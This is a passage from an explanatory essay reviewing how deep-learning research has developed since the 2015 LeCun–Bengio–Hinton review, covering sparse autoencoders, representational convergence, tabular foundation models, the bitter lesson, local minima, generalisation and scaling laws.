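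Researchers try to recover the individual features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer that is usually much wider than the representation under study. They train it to reproduce the representation with only a few hidden units active, for example by keeping only the 128 largest of 16,384 values. Each hidden unit then tends to represent one direction that recurs across many inputs. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features this way from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it.

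Such features could be an artefact of the method, since researchers choose how many to look for and how many can be active at once. Bangachev and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained sparse autoencoders on many models and found that the extracted features often agreed better between an image model and a language model than the original representations did. But a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions that are added together, so it will miss anything the network stores in another form.

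Superposition refines the review's account of distributed representations. The features themselves are also spread over many units, which makes it harder to check what they are.

### Does the match with the brain improve with scale?

The review cited a study in which a ConvNet accounted for half the variance in the activity of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. In such studies, researchers show the same images to the animal and the network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's units to the recorded activity and test the fit on new images. For some years, networks that classified images better also tended to predict neural activity better.

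That trend has flattened. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks of different sizes, trained under controlled conditions on different amounts of data. As the networks grew, their match with neurons in the monkey's visual pathway levelled off, but their match with people's choices in object recognition tasks kept improving.

The evidence for language is similar but less settled. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that the match between models and brain activity tends to rise with model size. One study found that prediction improved with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. Another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, because a longer vector gives the weighted sum more numbers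 to work with, whatever they represent. In that comparison, the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed. A third found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, was enough for a nearly maximal match.

### When can training find a hierarchy?

Even if images and sentences are hierarchical, nobody knows their true hierarchy, which makes it hard to study whether a network can discover the levels from a realistic number of examples. In 2023, Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues therefore introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data with a known hierarchy.

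Each class in their model expands into a short string of symbols, and each symbol expands into another string, for a fixed number of levels. Every symbol has several alternative expansions, or synonyms, which are chosen at random in advance and never shared between symbols. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and must predict the class. With 8 classes, 8 synonyms per symbol, 3 levels and strings of 2, the class becomes 2 symbols, then 4, then 8. Generating an input takes seven choices of synonym (one at the top level, two in the middle and four at the bottom), each with eight options. That gives 8⁷ possible inputs per class, about 2.1 million, and 8⁸ in total, about 16.8 million.

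According to the theory, the number of examples a deep network needs is on the order of the number of classes times the number of synonyms raised to the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. A fourth level lengthens the input from 8 symbols to 16 and raises the estimate to 32,768 examples, while the number of possible inputs rises to about 280 trillion. In general, the number of examples grows as a power of the input length (here, its cube), while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially.

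The saving comes from synonyms, which are pairs of symbols that stand for the same hidden symbol. For any given class, two synonyms occur equally often. Once there are enough examples for these frequencies to stand out from chance, gradient descent can give the synonyms the same representation. The network has then undone one level and has fewer left to learn. Each extra level weakens the link between a pair at the bottom and the class at the top, which is why the number of levels appears as an exponent in the predicted number of examples. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, once deep networks had trained on about the predicted number of examples, swapping synonyms no longer changed their hidden-layer representations. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples that grew with the number of possible inputs.

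This is the best available account of how depth could produce the selective, invariant representations that the review described. It works only if individual low-level features give some clue to the answer. In the XOR problem, neither input alone gives any clue, so a network would find no frequencies to detect in a hierarchy built from such rules. Real images also have noise, movable parts and no fixed number of synonyms, so the formula explains why learning is possible but can't predict how many photographs a network needs.

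### The same picture with different insides

A network that gives every right answer may still have an untidy representation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors picked images they liked, and the program made altered copies of the networks behind them, sometimes with extra units. One line of networks eventually produced an image of a skull, although nobody had set a target.

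Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a conventional network to draw the same skull. Since the only inputs are pixel positions, one can display each hidden unit's behaviour over all possible inputs as a picture. The two networks produced matching images, but their hidden units behaved differently. The evolved network built its image from regular patterns that later units reused, and changing one of its weights tended to vary the skull in a coherent way. The conventional network had what they call a fractured entangled representation.

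"Fractured" means that a network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms. A symmetrical face needs only one description of an eye, used on both sides, but a network can learn each eye separately. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things interfere. The paper's example is an image generator in which the units that change hair colour also change the leaves in the background. The paper compares such networks to a program full of copied and slightly altered code, which may run correctly but be hard to extend.

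A toy example like this can prove that the same output does not imply the same representation, which counts against the common inference that a model must represent its subject well because it performs well. It can't show how fractured a large language model's representations are. The trained network had one picture to copy and saw every pixel, so it could represent the two eyes separately without losing accuracy. A large model has to predict trillions of tokens with a limited number of weights and does better if it reuses what it has learned. The two skull networks also had very different histories. The evolved one grew from a small network and went through many rounds of human selection, and any of these differences might account for its more orderly representation. Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and they do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better or that gradient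 descent always leads to fracture.

### Do different networks converge on one representation?

The skulls suggest that two networks can do the same job in unrelated ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks instead come to represent data more alike as they grow more capable. They expected this even when some networks learn from images and others from text, because all the data come from the same world. They also argued that training a network on more tasks and data leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. The 2015 review did not predict this, but if the hypothesis is right, the features that networks learn depend more on the world than on the particular network.

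Huh and colleagues compared models by which items each one places close together, because the numbers in two representations differ in order and meaning and cannot be matched one by one. They gave photographs to an image model and the photographs' captions to a language model, then found the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model. For example, if k is 2 and the item is a white wolf in snow, the image model's nearest photographs might show a Samoyed and a ski slope, while the language model's nearest captions describe a Samoyed and a grey wolf. Only the Samoyed is in both sets, so the item scores 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average of this score over all items. It is 1 if the neighbourhoods are identical and about k divided by the number of items if they are unrelated.

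Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each captioned image, they measured how many of its 10 nearest neighbors (k = 10) were the same in both models. Better language models had a higher overlap with image models, and Huh and colleagues took this trend as evidence of convergence.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues objected in 2026 that similarity scores also rise for reasons unrelated to how alike the models' representations are. They shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recomputed the scores, and counted only the amount by which the original scores exceeded this baseline. Global measures, which compare all the distances between items at once, gave large models high scores even with shuffled captions. After the correction, the rise in scores with model size largely disappeared for global measures but remained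 for neighbour overlap. The researchers concluded that the representations become more alike in which items are close together, but not in the layout of the whole space.

In April 2026, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested even the local agreement in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among 1,024 items, the lists of ten neighbours from one image model and one language model shared 1.35 items on average, an overlap of 0.135. When the models chose neighbours from a collection of 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other vehicles as possible neighbours, so both models find them. In a large one, the image model may choose cars in the same pose while the language model chooses captions about the same make.

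They also tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the original study. When they ranked the models by their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, the overlap with image models stopped rising among the most recent ones.

Two replies followed in the autumn. One of them, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), argued in October that the fall to 0.008 was at least partly due to the size of the collection. An item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the same k tests finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues had already found that the overlap stayed steady when k grew with the collection, at one neighbour per hundred items. The two groups agree on much of the data but interpret it differently. If models shared a single representation, they should agree on fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. Models of the same kind mostly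 did, so the low figure still counts against the strong form of the hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues had a stronger objection to the correction by Gröger and colleagues, which used the highest score among all pairs of layers. The chance level of that maximum can grow with model size. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85), but the trend stayed positive when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall layout converges.

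In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced the stalled trend partly to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of what is visible. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a broad knowledge test and its overlap with an image model was 0.66, against 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's content seems to matter more than its length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with overlap. The overlap between image and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. These comparisons used sets of 1,024 items, so they support convergence on coarse categories but do not address the finer disagreement.

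The sparse features that Bangachev and colleagues describe could explain the partial agreement. If networks learn many of the same attributes but give them different strengths, they will all place a wolf close to a Samoyed but differ in which of two wolves they place closer. Bangachev and colleagues also found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models matched more closely for common words than for rare ones, as one would expect if limited data add noise to each representation.

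*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on the philosophy of mind to argue that agreement between models is also weak evidence about what they represent. An internal state that correlates with dogs may also correlate with a certain pattern of light, or with a horse in bad light, and the correlation can't show which of these the state represents. An image model and a language model might both place the white wolf next to other wolves because of the wolf, or because the photographs and the captions both contain snow. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the feature inside the network and observe the effect on its answers.

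## Does one learning procedure work for every kind of data?

Deep networks are now standard tools for three of the four scientific problems on which the review reported early wins. For the fourth, predicting the activity of drug molecules, methods that use hand-engineered features are still competitive.

### The review's own examples

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider try to identify which jets, or narrow sprays of particles, began with a bottom quark. The ATLAS collaboration used to run several hand-designed algorithms, each looking for one sign, such as a point where a short-lived particle had decayed. A neural network then combined their results. In 2025 the collaboration described a replacement called GN2, a transformer that works directly from the particle tracks. When both systems were set to accept 70% of bottom-quark jets, GN2 let through 3.5 times fewer charm-quark jets.

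There has been similar progress in predicting the effects of mutations in non-coding DNA. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts, among other things, how active the genes in that stretch will be. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best competing model on 24 of 26 tests of mutation effects. ConvNets also helped the FlyWire consortium map the brain circuits of an adult fruit fly. The wiring diagram, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons. The ConvNets traced the neurons through electron microscope images, but correcting the result still took an estimated 33 person-years.

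Drug activity has been harder for deep learning to predict. In 2022 Derek van Tilborg and colleagues compared 24 methods on 30 drug targets, paying special attention to pairs of molecules with nearly identical structures but very different potencies. All the methods struggled with such pairs, and those that used hand-engineered descriptions of molecules did better than deep networks that learned their own. In a 2025 contest on unpublished data from a coronavirus drug programme, older methods remained competitive at predicting potency, while deep learning was clearly better at predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. One likely reason for the difficulty with drug activity is that the data for a single target often cover only a few hundred or a few thousand molecules.

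Language, about which the review was more cautious, became deep learning's largest success.

All these networks learn by backpropagation and gradient descent, so the learning procedure is general, but their architectures are less uniform. AlphaGenome, for example, uses convolution to find short patterns in DNA and attention to connect distant ones. How much an architecture should assume about its data is a separate question, which researchers have tested most thoroughly on images.

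### Built-in assumptions or more images

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which treats an image much as a language model treats a sentence. It cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, and combines information across patches through attention. A ConvNet's early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, whereas a vision transformer has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours and that neighbours are usually more relevant to each other than distant patches are.

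The vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than ConvNets of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, and a larger version did worse than a smaller one. After pre-training on about 300 million labelled images from a private Google collection, the largest transformer ranked the correct ImageNet category first for 88.6% of images, compared with 87.5% for the best ConvNet pre-trained on the same collection, and needed about a quarter of the computation. Building a correct assumption into a network gives it something it could otherwise learn only from a great many examples, so the advantage disappears when there are enough examples.

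The amount of data was only part of the explanation. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a transformer of the same design on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with the Google team's 77.9%. Much of the gain came from altering the training images more aggressively, for instance by blending two photographs or pasting part of one into another. These alterations also contain assumptions, because someone has to know which changes leave an image's label correct. Mirroring a photograph of a dog does, for example, but mirroring the letter "b" does not.

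ConvNets have caught up with vision transformers when trained on very large datasets. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind pre-trained ConvNets on four billion images and reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Transformers are still the usual choice for large image models, partly because the same design can also process text. ConvNets remain common where memory or speed is limited. The largest of Meta's DINOv3 image models, released in 2025, is a transformer with seven billion parameters, and the smaller models trained to imitate it include ConvNets.

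### Tables of mixed columns

A hospital table might have columns for age, weight, postcode and diagnosis. These columns have no natural order, so a network can't benefit from processing neighbouring ones together. Knowledge also transfers poorly between tables, because a 3 may be a number of children in one table and a stage of cancer in another. For about two decades, the best methods for such data used decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one column, such as "is age above 65?". Gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

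In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared three tree-based methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 data sets, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows. They tried about 400 settings per method on each data set, and the tree-based methods stayed ahead no matter how long the search ran. They then altered the data sets to find out why.

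- Smoothing the answers in the training data, so that abrupt jumps became gentle slopes, lowered the trees' accuracy considerably but hardly affected the networks. This suggests that real tables contain irregular patterns that the networks had not been learning in the first place.
- Many columns turned out to be useless. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when half the columns were gone. Plain networks suffered more from useless columns, and adding columns of random numbers widened their deficit.
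- Mixing the columns together reversed the ranking, and the networks came out ahead of the trees.

The mixing experiment, which randomly rotates the data, is the most revealing. If a risk jumps at age 65 and does not depend on weight, a tree can represent it with a single threshold on age. A rotation could replace the two columns with u = 0.8·age + 0.6·weight and v = 0.8·weight − 0.6·age. This loses no information, since age is 0.8u − 0.6v, but the boundary becomes a slanted line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many thresholds. A plain network does equally well on either version because its first layer forms weighted sums of the columns. This flexibility is a disadvantage on ordinary tables, where columns such as age and weight are more meaningful than most mixtures of them, because the network has to learn that from the data.

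With careful tuning and averaging of several models, networks performed roughly as well as boosted trees by 2025. Pre-training brought a larger change. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, described TabPFN, a transformer that takes in a whole table at once, with answers for only some of the rows, and fills in the missing answers without changing its weights. It learned to do this from about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program generated a random network of causes and effects and passed random numbers through it, using small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. The program chose some points in the network as columns and one as the answer, then hid the answer in some of the rows. Pre-training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

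On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning. On a scale where 1 is the best result on each table and 0 the worst, it averaged 0.939 with default settings, while CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.752. TabPFN is also good at fitting the abrupt jumps that earlier networks fitted poorly, which is less surprising given that decision trees helped generate its training data.

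Several companies and universities now build such "tabular foundation models". Two public benchmarks rank them by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 300-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons. TabArena contains 51 tables and tests models on randomly chosen rows. BeyondArena contains 142 tables, some with a million rows, and many of its tests use rows from later dates than the training data or from groups absent from it, such as a new hospital. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reported that its largest model ranked first on both benchmarks. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) listed the positions of many older methods in October.

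| Method | TabArena Elo | BeyondArena Elo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular-L (foundation model) | 1962 | 1426 | Qu and colleagues |
| TabAbax (foundation model) | 1676 | 1238 | Cheng and colleagues |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined (boosted trees) | 1411 | 1150 | Cheng and colleagues |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined (boosted trees) | 1359 | 1113 | Cheng and colleagues |

The two columns have different zero points, so scores can be compared only within a column. The gap between Kumo Tabular-L and the tuned LightGBM is about 550 points on TabArena and half that on BeyondArena. Kumo Tabular-L's first place is less secure, since it won 49% of its TabArena comparisons with the runner-up, LimiX-2.

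BeyondArena also shows where foundation models are weak. When Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Beyond IID*, the foundation models then available were clearly the best choice on half of the tables and tied with the best older method on another fifth. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tests with new groups, and no other property of a table made a significant difference once these two were accounted for. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported in September that its new model ranked first overall, but that tuned ordinary networks still led on large tables and on tests with new groups or later dates. Kumo Tabular-L has since taken the overall lead, but its lowest ranks are also on large tables and new groups. In medicine, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in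 clinical predictions* that the older methods were just as good.

The people who run these benchmarks often compete in them. Several of BeyondArena's creators work at Prior Labs, and one of Kumo Tabular's authors helps maintain TabArena. Small differences between the top-ranked models therefore call for some caution. The overlap is less of a concern for the weaknesses, because BeyondArena reports them in its creators' own models.

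Results on tables therefore both support and qualify the review's claim. Deep learning now performs best on most tables, but for years the standard method of training a network on the raw data at hand did not. The new models perform best because they were first trained on millions of other tables.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible way of assigning answers to inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on inputs they have not seen. People sometimes cite this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, as proof that no single method can work for every kind of data.

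The XOR problem from the start of this account illustrates this. Its four inputs can be labelled with 0 or 1 in 16 ways. Suppose a learner has seen that (0,0) gives 0 and that (0,1) and (1,0) both give 1. Two labellings fit these examples: XOR, in which (1,1) gives 0, and OR, in which it gives 1. If both are equally likely, any prediction for (1,1) has an even chance of being right, whatever the method. The same is true of every unseen input in a larger problem if all labellings are equally likely.

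The theorem implies that every learner needs an inductive bias and will do badly on problems where that bias is wrong. Trees, for example, did badly on Grinsztajn and colleagues' rotated tables. But the theorem doesn't imply that images, DNA and tables need different learners, because it averages over all conceivable problems, almost all of which are pure noise. A table with 30 yes-or-no columns has about a billion possible rows, so there are about 2 to the power of a billion ways to give each row one of two labels. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 million of these labellings, which is a tiny fraction. This limit matters little in practice, because nearly all the other labellings look like a long series of coin tosses.

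The answer depends on whether the problems people care about have enough in common for one set of preferences to suit them. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that they do, because real data from very different fields tend to have simple underlying patterns and neural networks favour simple patterns even before training. How far this extends is an empirical question that a theorem about averages can't settle.

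TabPFN still depends on assumptions that people chose, but they wrote them into the program that generates its artificial training tables instead of into its architecture. This makes the assumptions unusually easy to inspect. According to Hollmann and colleagues, the network approximates the prediction a statistician would make after assuming that a new table came from the same random process as the artificial ones. The predictions are good if that process resembles the way real tables arise.

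### Where the hand work went

Researchers have done a great deal of engineering by hand on tabular models since TabPFN, much of it on the artificial data, although the review claims that deep learning needs little. Qu and colleagues gave some of their tables groups of related columns, like the items in a questionnaire, and code-like columns with more than 200 categories. They imitated several reasons for missing values, such as doctors ordering a laboratory test only for patients with a particular diagnosis. They also discarded tables whose answers a small set of decision trees could not predict.

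The choice of artificial training tables can matter more than the network's architecture. Cheng and colleagues improved both in an existing model, TabICLv2. On the 13 TabArena datasets where the answer is a number, the model's rating rose by 336 points, with 228 of those points coming from the better training tables alone. On the 38 datasets where the answer is a category, the rating rose by 76 points, and the better tables contributed 12. The relative importance of data and architecture can therefore differ even between two versions of one task.

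Language models get most of their training text from the web, and preparing it is largely a matter of deciding what to leave out. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by a large group of researchers, compared ways of filtering this text. The best method scored each page with a simple linear classifier, trained to prefer pages that resembled good answers to instructions and questions, and kept only the top tenth. A model with seven billion parameters trained on the result answered 64% of the questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, 6.6 percentage points more than the previous best model trained on open data, with 40% less computation. The researchers still chose the examples of good writing used to select the model's training text, although they did not design features for the model.

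Google DeepMind removed some built-in knowledge of geometry between two versions of AlphaFold, its program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Its last stage treated each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its design guaranteed that rotating the whole protein would not affect the prediction. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, replaced this stage with a more general one that starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. The new stage has no built-in rule about rotation, so the training program rotated and shifted each example at random to let the network learn that orientation does not matter.

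The change made the system useful for more kinds of molecules, including DNA and drugs, which are not chains of amino acids and did not fit the old design. It also introduced errors. In one benchmark, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions contained parts that were mirror images of the correct chemistry. The network also tended to wrongly predict compact shapes for floppy stretches of protein, which the team reduced by adding predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model to the training data. AlphaFold 3 kept some of the old design, including a step that compares amino acids three at a time because the distances between three points constrain each other.

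Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would have predicted the direction of this change. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems. This helped for a while, he wrote, but general methods that used more computation then overtook those systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the human effort had only moved to designing ConvNets that recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, and to collecting and labelling the data.

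AlphaFold 3 partly supports both views. The more general network performed better, as Sutton would expect, but its training data replaced part of the missing geometry with rotated examples and another model's predictions. Similarly, training the vision transformer on more heavily altered images made up for much of what its architecture left out.

The strongest recent case for Brooks's view is reinforcement learning with tasks written by experts. A model attempts a task many times, a grading rule scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A grading rule is harder to write for a legal memo than for a mathematics problem, where it can check the final answer, so companies pay lawyers to supply tasks, sample answers and rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should cover. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes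 job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for consultants to write sample market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The companies that organise this work earn billions of dollars a year.

Patel concludes that recent progress comes more from data than from better algorithms. One argument is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy a model's data, but not its training tricks, by collecting its answers. The short gap is suggestive evidence at best, because published research and staff who change jobs also spread training tricks quickly.

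A rubric describes what a good answer looks like, so it is closer to the labels that the review always assumed people would provide than to a hand-engineered feature. The review was right about features, which hardly anyone now designs by hand for images, speech or text. But people also criticized hand-engineered features because each new application needed laborious new work. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to artificial tables and image alterations, because one good set serves thousands of applications, but it does apply to expert-written tasks if every profession needs its own.

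Sutton does not consider today's language models clear evidence for the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said they rely heavily on human knowledge and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

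## Why does adding data, weights and computation keep helping?

Researchers had two reasons to doubt that larger networks would work better. Training might get stuck in poor local minima, and a network with more weights than training examples might memorise the examples and learn nothing general. Both can happen, but neither has stopped large networks from improving. Since 2017 researchers have also measured how fast errors fall as data, weights and computation grow.

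### Does training get stuck?

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) thought it "does not much matter" at which saddle point training stops, and cited two papers for this. One of them, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), starts from a result in physics about random functions of many variables. Among the points where the gradient of such a function is zero, those with higher values have a larger share of directions that lead down. A zero-gradient point with a high error therefore almost always has a direction that leads down, and true local minima have errors close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network for classifying images. But they considered saddle points a serious obstacle, because the surface around them is nearly level and gradient descent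 crosses it slowly.

The function x² − y² shows how slowly gradient descent can move away from a saddle point. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.001, the function falls from 1 to 0.01 in ten steps. It falls by only 0.02 over the next 15 steps, then by about 1 over the 13 after that. Someone who saw only the middle 15 steps could easily conclude that training had reached a minimum.

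Real networks are not random functions, so mathematicians studied them directly. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved that deep networks without any non-linear function have no poor local minima. But such networks can compute only what a single linear layer can. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proved that the result fails with even a slight non-linearity. It showed that networks with ReLU-like units have infinitely many local minima for almost all practical data sets.

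The two-unit network for XOR has such minima. Let h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 1), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 2), and the output be 0.5·h2 − 0.5·h1. The output is 0.5 for all four inputs, halfway between the correct answers, 0 and 1. The sums inside the ReLUs are all at least 1, so the network stays linear after any small change to its weights, and no linear function has a lower squared error on XOR than a constant 0.5. Training that started at these weights would stay there, although a perfect solution exists. Adding the same positive amount to the constants in h1 and h2 gives infinitely many more settings like this one.

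In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) measured how often training gets stuck near a local minimum. They generated the right answers with one small network and trained a second network to reproduce them. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of network sizes and used a computer-assisted proof to confirm that the stuck runs were near local minima.

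| Hidden units in the target network | Stuck runs, same size | Stuck runs, one extra unit | Stuck runs, two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

A network that is only just large enough for its task usually gets stuck, while a slightly larger one rarely does. Even the stuck networks did fairly well. Those with 20 units had an average error of 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for always guessing the average answer.

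Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) explained the traps in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. In a stuck network, one or more units point in the opposite direction to the units they should match, and the other units cancel the resulting error, so the gradient is zero. When the trained network and the network it had to match each had 17 units, 13% of runs reached the best solution. Adding one unit to the trained network raised this to 59%, and adding two raised it to 99.6%. The first extra unit eliminated every trap with a single reversed unit, but many traps with three or four reversed units remained. In a second set of runs, which compared training methods, the success rate with two extra units was 78%. It rose to 99.5% when the output weights could also change, as they do in ordinary networks.

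These results support the review's claim that poor minima are rare, but only for *large* networks, as the review specified. No one has yet proved this in general for networks of realistic size, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes it as something researchers believe. Making a network deeper can also make it harder to train. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain ConvNet with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and passed its result unchanged through the remaining layers. They solved this by adding each block of layers' input to its output, a design used in ResNet-50.

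### Why don't large networks just memorise?

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, and trained ordinary ConvNets on them. The networks reached 100% training accuracy, which they could do only by memorising the labels. One network, with about 1.6 million weights, classified 86% of new photographs correctly when trained on the true labels, even without special measures against overfitting. When trained on random labels, it got 10% right, as expected from guessing.

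This was a problem for theories that explain generalisation by a model's capacity. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is based on how well a type of model can fit labels chosen by coin toss. A network that can fit any labels gets the worst possible score, and the resulting bound allows it to be wrong on every new image. The network's capacity was the same in both experiments, so it can't explain why the network generalised in one and not the other.

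The traditional picture of overfitting was also incomplete. As a model gets more weights, its error on new data first falls, because it captures more of the pattern, and then rises, because it starts fitting noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the error can fall again if the model keeps growing after it fits every training example. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019. The error tends to peak when the model is just large enough to fit all its training data. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in ConvNets and transformers. They also found that near the peak, four times as much training data could make a model worse. More data moves the peak to larger models, so a model that was past the peak may end up at it.

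A small linear example shows why extra weights can reduce the damage from noise. Suppose a training example has the target 1 by accident, and each of its features is 0.1. A model with one weight fits this example only if the weight is 10. On a new example whose feature is 0.5, its prediction is off by 5. A model with 100 features can fit the same training example with weights of 0.1 each. On a new example whose features are randomly 0.5 or −0.5, most of the contributions cancel, and the prediction is typically off by about 0.5. Many other settings of the 100 weights also fit the training example, and some predict very badly, but gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

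In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argued that none of this requires a new theory. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and simple linear models show the same effects. Wilson's explanation is a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost anything but is biased toward simple solutions when several fit the data. His main example is a polynomial whose coefficients are penalized more heavily for higher powers of x. Suppose the model is w1·x + w2·x², and the penalty is 10 times the square of w1 plus 100 times the square of w2. Both y = x and y = x² fit the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the mixture with the smallest penalty is nearly a straight line, with w1 = 0.91 and w2 = 0.09. If a third point is added at (2, 4), the only fit this model allows is y = x². A model restricted to straight lines, which is a hard bias, cannot fit all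 three points.

An old theorem makes this precise. Choose a rule that gives every possible model a probability P before anyone sees the data, with simpler models getting more. Then, except with a small probability δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. If a trained model compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69·C. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits will have an error on new data at most 26 percentage points above its training error. But a list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, and a model that has memorised it can't be much smaller. The formula then gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Unlike capacity, compressed size can therefore distinguish Zhang and colleagues' two cases. According to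 Wilson, the best such guarantee for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 puts its error below 16.6%, which is close enough to real results to be useful.

The theorem gives a guarantee about a trained network, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a compressible one. It also doesn't explain why larger networks tend to be more compressible, which Wilson calls an open question. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* attributes double descent to a bias built into the training method. Wilson thinks the training method matters less, because simple solutions take up a growing share of the possible weight settings as a network grows. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which researchers guessed weights at random until a network fit its training data. Networks found this way generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way, though guessing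 is feasible only for very small problems.

Many language models have fewer weights than training examples. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, trained on about 37 tokens per weight. Its developers worried less about memorisation than about how to divide a given amount of computation between model size and training text.

### From "more data helps" to a formula

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on larger and larger portions of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In every case the error followed a power law. It was proportional to the number of examples raised to an exponent between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data when the exponent is −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much when it is −0.07. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but hardly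 changed the exponent.

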